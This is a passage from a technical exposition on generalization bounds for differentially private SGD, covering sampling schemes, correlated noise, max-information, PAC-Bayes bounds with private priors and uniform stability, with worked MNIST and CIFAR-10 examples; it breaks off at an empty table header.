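A generalization bound based on Poisson accounting does not apply to a run that shuffles its data. For the run with noise multiplier 0.5, the Poisson formula limits the gap for the 0–1 loss to 0.052. That run was actually shuffled, and counting every use gives a limit of 1.0, which is vacuous. The gap may still be small, but the 0.052 limit is unproven.

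At high noise, how much the bound loosens depends on the number of epochs. For one epoch of the running example, the argument with unknown positions raises the bound only slightly, from 0.0050 to 0.0071. For 20 epochs with a new shuffle each epoch, the Poisson formula gives 0.022, but the proof that covers this data order gives 0.22, or less if the measured gradient variance is small.

### Sampling schemes that match their accounting

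Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, extended the comparison to several epochs and found that shuffling can require much more noise than Poisson subsampling for the same privacy guarantee, even with a new shuffle every epoch. They then made Poisson subsampling practical for large datasets by truncating batches to a fixed capacity $B$, set above the average batch size. They pad smaller batches with zero-weight dummy examples and drop random examples from larger ones.

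If $\Psi$ is the probability that a batch exceeds the capacity, truncation adds at most $T(1+e^\varepsilon)\Psi$ to $\delta$. In the running example with a capacity of 800, $\Psi$ is below $10^{-13}$, so truncation adds less than $10^{-9}$ to $\delta$ over 20 epochs.

In a generalization bound, the correction for truncation should be added to the gap rather than to the mutual information, because a small additive change in probability does not limit the change in mutual information. The distributions of the truncated and untruncated runs differ by at most $T\Psi$ in total variation, so for a loss between 0 and 1, the expected gap changes by at most $2T\Psi$, which is again less than $10^{-9}$.

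Chua and colleagues tested the scheme by training a model to predict clicks on 46 million online advertisements. At equal noise, truncated Poisson batches and shuffled batches gave similar accuracy. At equal privacy, Poisson batches did better for small $\varepsilon$, even though the comparison favored shuffling by using a lower bound on the noise it needs. Shuffling did slightly better for large $\varepsilon$. Without noise, Poisson batches did worse, possibly because they leave many examples unused in a single epoch.

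In balls-and-bins sampling, which several members of the same team proposed in 2025, each example goes into one randomly chosen batch per epoch, independently of the others. Each example is therefore used exactly once per epoch, as with shuffling, but the batch sizes vary and the positions of the other examples give no information about its own. Random allocation, which Feldman and Shenfeld analysed in the same year, generalizes this by using each example in a fixed number of randomly chosen steps.

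The effect on a generalization bound follows from the same vanishing cross terms as before. Compare a run with the example to a run without it, holding the other examples and their batches fixed. The chi-squared divergence for one epoch is

$$\frac{e^{1/z^2}-1}{S},$$

which is $1.0\times10^{-4}$ in the running example. Poisson subsampling gives the same value to leading order, so the limits of 0.0050, 0.011 and 0.022 apply here as well, to the digits shown. Unlike the argument for a single pass, this one survives reuse if the example gets a new random batch in every epoch. A balls-and-bins run therefore has a valid bound that is about ten times smaller than the one we can prove for the very similar procedure of reshuffling.

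### When the examples depend on each other

The chain-rule proof sets $I(Z_{-i};Z_i)$ to zero. With dependent examples this term is positive, and no amount of noise reduces it.

In a Gaussian time series where neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.9 and each value depends on the past only through the previous one, a value shares 1.1 nats of information with its two neighbours. For a 0–1 loss, the chain-rule bound then can't fall below $\tfrac12\sqrt{2\cdot1.1}\approx0.75$, even if $z$ is so large that the model learns nothing. The true gap in that case is zero, so the large value comes from the proof. Dependence between data points is still a real problem, even in a single pass, because weights just trained on Monday's data are not independent of Tuesday's.

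Shuffling doesn't help, because it moves the dependent examples without changing how much they depend on each other. The workable approach is to analyze units that are close to independent. In this series, two values 22 steps apart share less than 0.005 nats of information, about as much as one noisy step at $z=10$ can reveal about an example. Keeping only every 22nd value, or separating long blocks by gaps of that length, makes the dependence between units small but leaves far fewer units. With thousands of units, the remaining dependence still needs its own term in the bound.

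When each person contributes several records, the natural unit is the person. Under Poisson subsampling of records, five near-copies per person raise the limit for one epoch from 0.005 to 0.025, and they worsen the privacy-based bound by the same factor of five. Alternatively, one can put all of a person's records into the same batch and clip the sum of their gradients to length $K$, so that one person counts as one example did before. In both cases, the gap is measured against the expected loss on records from a new person, which is usually the relevant comparison.

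All these bounds compare the training error with the population risk, which is the error on data independent of the training set. A time-series forecaster is instead tested on the weeks right after the training period, which are not independent of it and may also follow a different distribution.

### When the noise is correlated across steps

Some private training methods, including the DP-FTRL method used for Android keyboards, subtract part of the earlier noise again in later steps. In the simplest case, the noise on the summed gradient at step $t$ is

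$$\kappa K(\zeta_t-\lambda\zeta_{t-1}),$$

where the $\zeta_t$ are independent standard Gaussian vectors, $\zeta_0=0$ and $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. Wang, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization Risk Bounds for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks Trained by DP-SGD with Correlated Noise*, explain why the usual analysis of the training loss breaks down. Given everything up to step $t-1$, the noise no longer averages to zero but to $-\kappa\lambda K\zeta_{t-1}$, and the current weights already depend on $\zeta_{t-1}$.

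The information bounds break at the same place, because the chain rule treats the noise in each step as new. The repair is to undo the correlation. If $Y_t$ is the noisy sum at step $t$, define

$$\tilde Y_t=Y_t+\lambda\tilde Y_{t-1},\qquad\tilde Y_0=0.$$

The two sequences contain the same information, since each can be computed from the other. The noise in $\tilde Y_t$ is just $\kappa K\zeta_t$, which is independent across steps. In exchange, the gradient of an example used at step $t$ now appears in every later step too, shrunk by a factor $\lambda$ each time. For one use this gives

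$$I(W_T;Z_i)\le\frac1{2\kappa^2}\sum_{k=0}^{T-t}\lambda^{2k}\ \le\ \frac{1}{2\kappa^2(1-\lambda^2)} .$$

With $\kappa=10$ and $\lambda=0.9$, the limit for the running example is 0.11. Substituting $\kappa$ for $z$ in the ordinary formula would give 0.05, less than half the correct value.

Correlated noise is attractive because it cancels in the final weights. Raising $\kappa$ to 23 brings the information per example back to at most the 0.005 nats of ordinary DP-SGD at $z=10$. Before scaling by the learning rate and batch size, the noise accumulated on each weight over 100 steps then has a standard deviation of about 32 instead of 100. For the linear loss with private features, this increases the gap from 0.004 to 0.012, while the bound from counting every use stays at about 0.05. We therefore can't use such a bound to tell whether correlated noise makes the gap larger.

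Combining correlated noise with random batches needs separate privacy accounting, because whether an example is used at one step then affects several steps. Lampert and colleagues prove their sharper results only for fixed batches that don't overlap and noise that is independent across steps. For Poisson subsampling or correlated noise, they use bounds derived from the privacy guarantee of the whole run.

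## High-probability bounds and their size on deep networks

Nearly all the limits so far concern the average gap over many training runs. Someone who trains a single model needs a limit for that model, and mutual information gives only a weak one. In the running example, the model and its training set share at most 300 nats, which is the leave-one-out limit of 0.005 nats for each of 60,000 examples. Consider the event that the population error exceeds the training error by more than 0.08. For a model that never used the training data, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of this event to $q=e^{-768}$. For the trained model, the data-processing inequality limits the probability $p$ only through

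$$p\,\log\frac1q\le I(W;S)+\log2,$$

which allows $p=0.39$.

This weakness comes from mutual information itself, not just from the proof. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* points out that a mutual information of $k$ allows a probability as high as $k/(2\log(1/q))$, which is about 0.2 here. For example, a procedure that reveals 1,500 nats about its data in one run out of five and nothing in the other four would still average 300.

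### Approximate max-information

The same paper introduced a measure that does control single runs. Let $S$ be the training set, $W$ the trained model and $S'$ a second dataset from the same distribution that played no part in training $W$. The $\beta$-approximate max-information between $W$ and $S$, written $I_\infty^\beta(W;S)$, is the smallest $k$ such that, for every event $E$ about a model and a dataset,

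$$\Pr[(W,S)\in E]\le e^{k}\,\Pr[(W,S')\in E]+\beta .$$

An event that is extremely unlikely for a model and an unrelated dataset therefore stays unlikely for a model and its own training data, unless $k$ is very large. In the example above, $k=750$ and $\beta=0.025$ would limit the probability of a gap above 0.08 to $e^{750-768}+0.025$, or about 2.5%. This is much tighter than the 39% bound that follows from 300 nats of mutual information.

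Proofs usually work with the information density, $\log\frac{p(W\mid S)}{p(W)}$, which measures how much more likely the training set $S$ made the model $W$. Its average over runs is the mutual information. If the density exceeds $k$ in at most a fraction $\beta$ of runs, the max-information is at most $k$, so a bound on max-information concerns the upper tail of the density rather than its mean.

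*Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (2016) applies max-information to the case where an analyst looks at the data before choosing a statistical test. To keep the rate of false discoveries at $\alpha$, the analyst has to compare the p-value with $(\alpha-\beta)e^{-k}$ instead of $\alpha$. At $k = 750$ nats, almost no ordinary p-value would be below this threshold. Generalization bounds can still be useful at such a large $k$ only because a large gap on 60,000 independent examples is so improbable to begin with.

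Like mutual information, max-information cannot increase when the model is processed further. Regardless of the training method, a procedure with $N$ possible outputs has max-information at most $\log(N/\beta)$, so any model that fits in 134 bytes stays below 750 nats at $\beta=0.025$. The early papers state $k$ in bits, with $2^k$ in place of $e^k$. In those units, 750 nats is 1,082 bits.

### PAC-Bayes bounds and private priors

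The inequality that usually turns max-information into a limit on the risk comes from PAC-Bayes theory, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". It compares two error rates through the binary Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{kl}(q\Vert p)=q\log\frac qp+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

A PAC-Bayes bound covers a probability distribution over models. To use such a distribution, one draws fresh weights from it for each prediction, and its risk is the average risk of the draws. The prior $\pi$ is a distribution that someone fixes without looking at the training data. The posterior $\rho$ can be any distribution, including one that depends on the data. Despite the names, nobody has to apply Bayes' rule. For a loss between 0 and 1 and independent examples, the following holds with probability at least $1-\gamma$ for all posteriors at once:

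$$\mathrm{kl}\big(L_S(\rho)\,\Vert\,L_\mu(\rho)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\Vert\pi)+\log(2\sqrt n/\gamma)}{n}.$$

The 0–1 loss meets the range condition. Cross-entropy needs a cap, and one then divides it by the cap.

The term $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\Vert\pi)$ measures how far training has moved the model from the prior. Suppose both distributions are Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1 on every weight, and their means are a distance of 10 apart. The term is then $10^2/(2\cdot0.1^2)=5{,}000$ nats. With 60,000 examples and a training error of 3%, the bound guarantees only that the population error is at most about 15%. A prior closer to the trained weights would make the term smaller, but choosing one normally requires the training data.

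Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, showed that a differentially private algorithm can choose the prior from the training data itself. Max-information makes the argument short. For any fixed prior, the inequality fails with some small probability $\gamma'$. If a private algorithm chose the prior from $S$, the probability of failure is at most $e^k\gamma'+\beta$. Setting $\beta=\gamma/2$ and $\gamma'=e^{-k}\gamma/2$ gives

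$$\mathrm{kl}\big(L_S(\rho)\,\Vert\,L_\mu(\rho)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\Vert\pi)+I_\infty^{\gamma/2}(W;S)+\log(4\sqrt n/\gamma)}{n}.$$

Lampert and colleagues use this form and add a corollary that matters most for DP-SGD. The KL term is zero when the posterior equals the prior, even if the prior puts all its probability on the one model that DP-SGD produced. The corollary therefore applies directly to that model, without randomly drawing weights.

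The inequality limits $\mathrm{kl}$, so the bound on the population risk is the largest $p$ for which $\mathrm{kl}(L_S\Vert p)$ is at most the right-hand side, $c$. Pinsker's inequality gives a simpler bound, $L_\mu\le L_S+\sqrt{c/2}$, but it is much looser when the training error is small. At $c=0.02$ and zero training error, the exact inversion gives about 0.02 and Pinsker's inequality gives 0.1.

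### How much max-information a private run has

Lampert and colleagues limit the max-information in three ways, which need different amounts of knowledge about the training run.

**From one $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ pair.** For independent examples, $\beta=\beta_0+n\delta$ and any $u>0$,

$$I_\infty^\beta(W;S)\le\frac{n(1+u)\varepsilon^2}{8}+\frac{\log(1/\beta_0)}{u}+\frac{n\delta}{\beta_0}\big(e^{2\varepsilon}+\varepsilon-1+e^{2u\varepsilon}\big).$$

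The failure probability $\beta$ can't go below $n\delta$, as a variant of the earlier record-publishing procedure shows. This variant publishes one randomly chosen training record and its position with probability $n\delta$, and a blank otherwise, so it is still $(0,\delta)$-private. If each record is equally likely to take any of $M$ values, the published record matches the training set with probability $n\delta$, but matches an unrelated dataset with probability only $n\delta/M$. For $\beta<n\delta$, the max-information is then at least $\log M+\log(1-\beta/(n\delta))$, which grows without limit as $M$ does.

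This floor on the failure probability rules out many published guarantees. With 60,000 examples and $\delta=10^{-5}$, $n\delta$ is 0.6, so the guarantee could fail in 60% of runs. Keeping $\delta$ below $1/n$, as is usually advised, ensures only that the failure probability can be below 1. For $\beta=0.025$, $\delta$ has to be below about $4\times10^{-7}$. The earlier bound in the 2016 paper on hypothesis testing required $\beta$ to be at least of order $n\sqrt{\delta/\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon=1$ and the same $\beta$, $\delta$ would have to be around $10^{-13}$, even ignoring constants.

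With $\delta=0$, the best choice of $u$ gives $n\varepsilon^2/8+\varepsilon\sqrt{n\log(1/\beta)/2}$. Successive bounds have reduced the penalty for a private prior. *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound* (2017) used a bound in which an $\varepsilon$-private prior adds $2\varepsilon^2$ to the right-hand side. Dziugaite and Roy's theorem adds about $\varepsilon^2/2$, and the new bound adds about $\varepsilon^2/8$.

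**From Rényi differential privacy.** If the run satisfies $(\alpha,\varepsilon)$-RDP for replace-one neighbours and $\beta=\beta_1+\beta_2$, then

$$I_\infty^\beta(W;S)\le v+2\sqrt{v\log\tfrac1{\beta_2}}+\frac{\log(1/\beta_2)}{\alpha-1},\qquad v=\frac n8\Big(\varepsilon+\frac{\log(4/\beta_1)}{\alpha-1}\Big)^2 .$$

No $\delta$ appears, so there is no floor on the failure probability. Increasing the order $\alpha$ raises $\varepsilon$ but shrinks the other terms. The best order does not depend on the data, so one can choose it freely. This version covers any training procedure with a Rényi guarantee, including those with Poisson subsampling and many epochs.

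**From the noise in a single pass.** For DP-SGD with $T$ fixed, disjoint batches of independent examples, each used once,

$$I_\infty^\beta(W;S)\le\frac{Tb}{2z^2}+\min_{u}\frac1u\Big[\log\frac1\beta-\frac T2\log\Big(1-\frac b{z^2}(u+u^2)\Big)\Big],$$

where $u$ ranges over the positive values that keep the inner logarithm defined. The leading term is $Tb/z^2$, which for a full pass is $n/z^2$, or 600 nats in the running example. The remaining 150 nats pay for the failure probability.

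The proof follows the information density through the steps. At step $t$, let $G_t$ be the sum of clipped gradients minus its expected value given the earlier steps, measured in units of the noise. The density is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^T\Big(\langle\xi_t,G_t\rangle+\tfrac12\lVert G_t\rVert^2+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\lVert G_t\rVert^2\Big),$$

where $\xi_t$ is the standard Gaussian noise of that step. Because the gradients in a batch are independent and have length at most $K$, the average of $\lVert G_t\rVert^2$ is at most $b/z^2$. Lampert and colleagues then bound the exponential average of the random terms one step at a time, and Markov's inequality turns this into a limit on the tail. The number of weights never enters, since only the length of $G_t$ matters.

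A generalization bound does not need the last term in the sum, which comes from comparing the run with runs on fresh data. The PAC-Bayes argument works with any reference distribution over models that does not depend on the training set, so one can instead compare with a run that uses the expected gradient sum at every step. This removes the last term, and with it the $Tb/(2z^2)$ at the front of the formula, which is 300 nats here.

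The table shows these limits for the running example, with a total failure probability of 5% and a training error of 3%. The exact calculation for one Gaussian step gives $\varepsilon\approx1.02$ at $\delta=10^{-8}$.

| What the limit uses | Information, in nats | Limit on population error |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon=1.02$, $\delta=10^{-8}$ | 8,100 | 0.21 |
| Rényi guarantee, fixed batches | 3,900 | 0.13 |
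| Noise in a single pass | 750 | 0.065 |
| The same, expected gradients as reference | 450 | 0.056 |
| Rényi guarantee, Poisson subsampling | 60 | 0.039 |

The last row applies only to a run that forms its batches by Poisson subsampling.

The single-pass limit also covers all the intermediate weights, because the proof assumes that the algorithm releases every update. Choosing the best of the 100 checkpoints, even by exact training error, adds only $\log 100 = 4.6$ nats.

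### A 1.2-million-weight network on MNIST

Lampert and colleagues tested their bounds on a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 600 units and 1,198,210 weights. They trained it on all 60,000 MNIST images with DP-SGD, using the Adam update rule, which rescales the step for each weight. The noise multiplier was between 10 and 100. One training version made a single pass through the data in 12 batches of 5,000 images. The other used Poisson subsampling with the same average batch size for up to 20 epochs.

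With Poisson subsampling, the trained network has a training error of 0.164 and a max-information of at most 1,224 nats. The logarithmic term adds at most about 19 nats, including the cost of choosing among training settings. The right-hand side of the inequality is therefore

$$c=\frac{1{,}224+19}{60{,}000}\approx0.0207 .$$

The bound on the error rate is the largest $p$ with $\mathrm{kl}(0.164\Vert p)\le0.0207$. The divergence is 0.0043 at $p=0.20$ and 0.0216 at $p=0.25$, so the solution lies between them. Bisection gives $p=0.248$, so with 95% confidence, this network misclassifies at most 24.8% of new digits. Pinsker's inequality would have given a looser bound of 26.6%.

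Next, they used the private weights as the centre of a Gaussian prior and trained a Gaussian posterior to minimize the bound. This training uses the images without noise, so the privacy guarantee doesn't cover the result, though the generalization bound still holds.

| Prior | Max-information | Training error, private model | Limit, private model | Training error, posterior | Limit, posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
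| Random centre, no data | – | – | – | 0.104 | 0.325 |
| DP-SGD, single pass | 1,381 | 0.238 | 0.337 | 0.163 | 0.273 |
| DP-SGD, Poisson subsampling | 1,224 | 0.164 | 0.248 | 0.144 | 0.233 |

Of the three posteriors, the one from a random centre fits the training images best but has the worst bound, because it lies so far from its prior. Poisson subsampling does better than the single pass mainly because it permits several epochs, which lowers the training error.

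The single-pass formula gives exactly 1,381 nats at $z=10$, so that run used the same noise multiplier and number of examples as the running example. At the same failure probability, the running example has only about 830 nats. The difference comes from the batches, because 12 large steps give the information density a heavier tail than 100 smaller ones. At a fixed noise multiplier, batches of a single example would give the tightest limit, but the noise would overwhelm every update.

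Dziugaite and Roy's earlier experiment on MNIST gave a smaller upper bound of 0.21 on the error of a classifier with a test error of 0.12. Their prior comes from a Gibbs distribution, which gives each set of weights a probability proportional to $e^{-\tau\cdot\text{training loss}}$. One exact draw from it satisfies pure differential privacy with $\varepsilon=2\tau\Delta/n$ for a loss of range $\Delta$. But nobody can sample exactly from such a distribution for a neural network, so they approximated it with Langevin dynamics. They proved that the bound still holds if the approximate draw is close enough to an exact one, but there is no practical way to check this.

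Their bound also loosens as the classifier improves. Raising $\tau$ for the posterior lowered the test error to 0.07 and then 0.06, but the bound rose to 0.35 and then 0.65. An older bound for Gibbs distributions was vacuous at both settings. Lampert and colleagues' bounds are no tighter at comparable errors, but they hold for the algorithm that actually ran.

### CIFAR-10

Lampert and colleagues trained three convolutional networks on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, using DP-SGD with Poisson subsampling. They describe the resulting bounds as the first non-vacuous ones for networks of this size under a practical algorithm, obtained without compressing the network or setting data aside.

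| Weights | Max-information | Training error, private model | Limit, private model | Training error, posterior | Limit, posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,946 | 757 | 0.705 | 0.780 | 0.534 | 0.716 |
| 5,851,338 | 342 | 0.748 | 0.797 | 0.629 | 0.782 |
| 13,193,930 | 757 | 0.782 | 0.848 | 0.648 | 0.757 |

Random guessing among the ten classes gives an error rate of 0.9, so all six bounds prove that the networks learned something, but not that they learned much. With a random centre for the prior, the bounds for the two larger networks are vacuous. The smallest and largest networks have the same max-information of 757 nats, although the largest has more than a thousand times as many weights.

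These limits are high because the training errors are high. Each limit is at most 0.075 above the private model's training error. To keep the max-information low, Lampert and colleagues used so much noise that the networks misclassify most of the images they trained on. Private training can be far more accurate on this dataset when it starts from a pretrained model. In the experiment by Mohammady and colleagues described earlier, a fine-tuned vision transformer reached 96.9% accuracy at $\varepsilon=0.5$ with Gaussian noise.

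Pretraining does not loosen these bounds, provided the pretraining data are independent of the CIFAR-10 training images. Suppose a fine-tuned model has a training error of 3% and satisfies replace-one privacy with $\varepsilon=0.5$ at $\delta=10^{-8}$. By the bound that uses the $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ pair alone, its population error is below about 10%. Applying this bound to a real model would first require recomputing the published $\varepsilon$ under these conventions.

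### The price of choosing among 100 settings

A bound for one run does not necessarily cover the best of many runs, because picking the best favours models that overfit by luck. Lampert and colleagues considered up to 100 combinations of clipping norm, learning rate and number of epochs. To account for the selection, they used a union bound, which gives each of the 100 combinations one hundredth of the allowed failure probability. All 100 bounds then hold together with the original confidence, so the final choice can depend on anything, including the exact training errors and the bounds themselves.

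The penalty grows only with the logarithm of the number of settings. Most of it comes from the max-information, which has to hold at a smaller $\beta$. In the single-pass MNIST run, the max-information rises from about 1,020 to 1,381 nats, which raises the limit on the private model's error from about 0.32 to 0.34. In the running example, the limit at a training error of 3% would rise from 0.065 to 0.068.

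Privacy accounting loosens the bound much more than the union bound does for the same search. A hundred runs on the same data multiply $\rho$ by 100 and the limit on the expected gap by 10, from 0.05 to 0.5 in the running example. The increase is larger because accounting has to cover someone who sees all 100 models and combines them in any way, while the union bound only has to certify each model separately. The union bound gives no privacy guarantee for the selected model.

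The list of settings has to be final before anyone looks at the data. If a researcher sees that a learning rate of 0.1 works best and then tries 0.15, the second run falls outside the list. The settings need not share the failure probability equally. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) describes the general version, an infinite list of priors with weights that add up to 1, where a prior of weight $w$ incurs a penalty of $\log(1/w)$. The most plausible settings can therefore get larger weights while unlikely ones stay on the list. The survey also notes a limit on private priors when a decision-making system collects its own data. The examples are then independent draws from one distribution only if a single fixed policy collected all of them.

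### More noise or more data

Like the limits on the expected gap, the single-pass limit barely improves with more data at a fixed noise multiplier, because the max-information term per example never falls below $1/z^2$. In the running example, with the same batch size and $z=10$, using ten times as much data lowers the limit at a training error of 3% only from 0.065 to 0.062.

Lampert and colleagues conclude from their analysis that the promising way to guarantee generalization is stronger privacy, not merely more data. Extra data can support stronger privacy if it goes into larger batches with a larger noise multiplier. In the earlier example with batches of 6,000 and $z=100$, the max-information falls below 90 nats and the limit falls to 0.033. Lampert and colleagues caution against using their results as a guide for practitioners, since a bound that holds for every data distribution is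 necessarily conservative.

### Maximal leakage and the number of weights

Issa and colleagues had earlier proved high-probability bounds for noisy training through maximal leakage, written $\mathcal L$ here. For the 0–1 loss,

$$\Pr\big[\,\lvert L_\mu(W)-L_S(W)\rvert\ge t\,\big]\le2\,e^{\mathcal L-2nt^2}.$$

This bound has no additive failure probability such as $\beta$. It allows training to reuse examples and covers any function of the intermediate weights, as does the bound of Pensia and colleagues. Its weakness is that leakage counts the worst case for every output, and the total grows with the number of weights.

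For Gaussian noise and clipped gradients, their formula depends on the ratio of the largest possible update to the noise, which is $b/z=60$ in the running example. The table gives the bound on the gap at 95% confidence, with the leakage summed over the 100 steps.

| Number of weights | Leakage, in nats | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 750 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 3,300 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 125,000 | vacuous |
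| 1,000,000 | 5.9 million | vacuous |

With only two weights, the leakage already equals the 750-nat bound on max-information, which holds for a network of any size. The max-information bound avoids the dependence on dimension because it uses the independence of the examples. Their gradients rarely all point in the same direction, so the sum of 600 clipped gradients usually lies within about $\sqrt{600}K$ of its mean, whereas the leakage bound has to allow for a sum of length $600K$.

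The dependence on dimension disappears in one case, when clipping limits the 1-norm of each gradient and the noise is Laplace. As the number of weights grows, Issa and colleagues' bound approaches a finite value, which in DP-SGD's notation is $bK/\lambda$ per step for Laplace noise of scale $\lambda$ on the summed gradient. With $\lambda=7.07$ and $K=1$, the leakage in the running example is at most 8,500 nats over 100 steps, and the bound on the gap is 0.27 for a network of any size. Laplace noise with 1-norm clipping also gives pure privacy, with $\varepsilon=0.28$ in this example. The max-information bound for pure privacy is about 690 nats, a twelfth of the leakage bound.

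## Stability, and what the noise costs in population risk

More noise makes every bound in the earlier sections smaller, but a bound based on uniform stability has no noise term. Uniform stability limits how much the model's loss can change when one training example changes, so the bound does not require a sub-Gaussian loss. But it does require a loss that is Lipschitz in the weights, with gradient norm at most $L$, and the simplest version also requires the loss to be convex and smooth.

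A training procedure $A$ is $\alpha$-uniformly stable if, for all replace-one neighbours $S$ and $S'$ and every example $Z$,

$$\mathbb E\big[\ell(A(S),Z)\big]-\mathbb E\big[\ell(A(S'),Z)\big]\le\alpha ,$$

where the expectation covers only the randomness of training. Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced the notion in 2002 for exact minimizers of a regularized loss, and Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, extended it to stochastic gradient descent.

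A stable procedure has an expected gap of at most $\alpha$. To see this, let $S^{(i)}$ be the training set with a fresh example $Z'$ in place of $Z_i$. The pair $(S^{(i)},Z')$ has the same distribution as $(S,Z_i)$, so the expected loss on the training example $Z_i$ equals $\mathbb E\,\ell(A(S^{(i)}),Z')$. The $i$-th term of the gap is therefore

$$\mathbb E\big[\ell(A(S),Z')-\ell(A(S^{(i)}),Z')\big],$$

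which compares two neighbouring datasets on the same example and is at most $\alpha$. The argument needs independent examples and nothing else.

### Two runs with the same noise

*Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates* (Bassily, Feldman and colleagues, 2019) extends the stability proof to noisy training. We run DP-SGD on $S$ and on $S'$ from the same starting point, with the same batches and the same noise vectors. We may pair the runs because each one still has the correct distribution on its own, and stability depends only on expected losses. Let $\Delta_t=\lVert W_t-W_t'\rVert$ be the distance between the runs after step $t$.

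Suppose the batch at step $t$ does not contain the replaced example. Both runs add the same noise vector, which cancels in the difference. As in the argument about later noise, neither a gradient step on a convex, $M$-smooth loss with $\eta\le2/M$ nor projection onto a convex region increases the distance between two points. So $\Delta_t\le\Delta_{t-1}$.

Now suppose the batch contains the replaced example. The update is the average of $b$ single-example updates, of which $b-1$ are the same in both runs and do not stretch the distance. In the remaining one, each run moves by at most $\eta L$, possibly in opposite directions. This gives

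$$\Delta_t\le\Delta_{t-1}+\frac{2\eta L}{b}.$$

On average, an example enters $Tb/n$ batches, so the final distance is at most $2\eta LT/n$. The loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and hence

$$\mathbb E\big[L_\mu(W_T)-L_S(W_T)\big]\le\frac{2\eta L^2T}{n}.$$

Averaging the parameters over all steps halves this limit, because a push at step $t$ affects only the later terms of the average. If the loss is also strongly convex, with curvature at least $\gamma$ in every direction, each step with $\eta\le1/M$ shrinks the distance by a factor of $1-\eta\gamma$. Hardt and colleagues show that the limit is then $2L^2/(\gamma n)$, however long training runs.

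The noise multiplier $z$ appears nowhere in the result. Ordinary SGD without noise has the same bound, so in this setting the noise neither produces generalization nor spoils it. A linear loss shows that the cancellation is real. Take $\ell(w,Z)=-w\cdot x$, where the data vectors $x$ have length $L$ and average to zero. A single pass without projection leaves

$$W_T=W_0+\frac\eta b\sum_{i=1}^n x_i+\text{noise}.$$

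The noise is independent of the data and, on average, does not change the loss on a training example or a new one. The gap is exactly $\eta L^2/b=\eta L^2T/n$ for every $z$, which is half the stability bound.

### The bound for the running example

Take two-class logistic regression on images scaled to length 1, for which gradient steps do not stretch distances at any learning rate up to 8. Its gradients have length at most 1, so $L=1$ and clipping at $K=1$ never changes a gradient. With $\eta=1$, the limit on the gap in logistic loss is

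$$\frac{2\cdot1\cdot100}{60{,}000}=0.0033,$$

or about 0.0017 for the averaged parameters, against a loss of 0.69 for pure guessing. At $\eta=8$, the limit is 0.027.

In a single pass, the gradient variance $V_t$ from the per-step bounds tightens the limit further. The two runs coincide until the step that uses the replaced example, and that step separates their weights by $\eta/b$ times the distance between two independent gradients at the same weights. That distance averages at most $\sqrt{2V_t}$, so the limit becomes $\frac{\eta L}{b}$ times the average of $\sqrt{2V_t}$ over the steps. With $V_t=\tfrac14$, the limit is 0.0012.

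Unlike the single-pass information bounds, the proof still holds when data is reused. It does not assume that the weights are independent of the next batch, so it covers cyclic order, reshuffling and random sampling, as long as the choice of batches does not depend on the data. For $E$ epochs the limit is $2\eta L^2E/b$, which grows linearly with $E$. Twenty epochs raise it from 0.0033 to 0.067, a factor of 20, whereas counting every use of the data raises the information bound by a factor of $\sqrt{20}$. More data lowers the limit only if it goes into larger batches or if training makes fewer passes.

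The 0–1 loss jumps and so is not Lipschitz, but the limit on the distance between the runs, here 0.0033, holds for any loss we evaluate afterwards. We can therefore use a ramp loss that is 1 for a misclassified image, 0 when the correct class wins by a score of at least 0.1, and linear in between. This loss changes by at most 10 per unit of distance in the weights, so the gap between its training and population values is at most 0.033 on average over runs. The population error rate is then at most the training ramp loss plus 0.033, again on average. The noise raises the training ramp loss by adding a random error with a standard deviation of up to about 0.17 to each score, which pushes many images below the margin of 0.1.

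Gradient clipping limits only one of the two factors of $L$ in the bounds of Hardt and colleagues, who remark that it limits $L$ directly. Clipping limits the size of each push to $\eta K/b$, but converting a distance between parameters into a difference in loss still requires the Lipschitz constant of the loss itself, so the product is $KL$ instead of $K^2$. Updates with clipped gradients can also increase the distance between parameters, though not in generalized linear models such as this one.

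### From the gap to population risk

The excess population risk is at most the gap plus the optimization error, which is the amount by which the training loss exceeds its minimum. This bound holds because the minimum training loss is on average no higher than the minimum population loss.

For a convex loss, a short calculation limits the optimization error. Let $w^*$ be the parameters we compare with, at distance $R$ from the starting point. Expanding the squared distance after a step gives

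$$\lVert W_t-w^*\rVert^2\le\lVert W_{t-1}-w^*\rVert^2-2\eta\,\tilde g_t\cdot(W_{t-1}-w^*)+\eta^2\lVert\tilde g_t\rVert^2 .$$

By convexity, the middle term is on average at least $2\eta$ times the excess loss at $W_{t-1}$. The squared length of the noisy gradient averages at most $L^2+d(zK/b)^2$, where $d$ is the number of weights. Summing over the steps, the averaged parameters have an optimization error of at most

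$$\frac{R^2}{2\eta T}+\frac{\eta L^2}{2}+\frac{\eta d}{2}\Big(\frac{zK}{b}\Big)^2 .$$

The last term comes from the noise, and Bassily and colleagues state it with twice this constant. In a single pass, each batch is fresh data, so the same calculation bounds the excess population risk directly. With several passes, the stability bound must be added to account for the gap between training and population loss.

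Suppose the logistic regression has $d=784$ weights, $R=2$ and $\eta=0.2$. At $z=10$ the three terms are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.022. The third term grows to 0.20 at $z=30$ and 2.2 at $z=100$, while the stability bound on the gap of the averaged parameters stays at 0.0003.

A rising upper bound does not prove that the risk rises, so we solve one case exactly. We extend the earlier construction, which has one private feature per example, by adding a common feature of size 0.013 whose sign always matches the label. The lowest possible population error is therefore zero. We train with the linear loss for a single pass under the running example's settings, varying only $z$. In units of $\eta/b$, the common feature raises every example's score by 10, a training example's own gradient adds 1 to its score, and the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of $10z$.

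| Noise multiplier $z$ | Training error | Population error | Gap, 0–1 loss | Gap, linear loss ($\eta=1$) |
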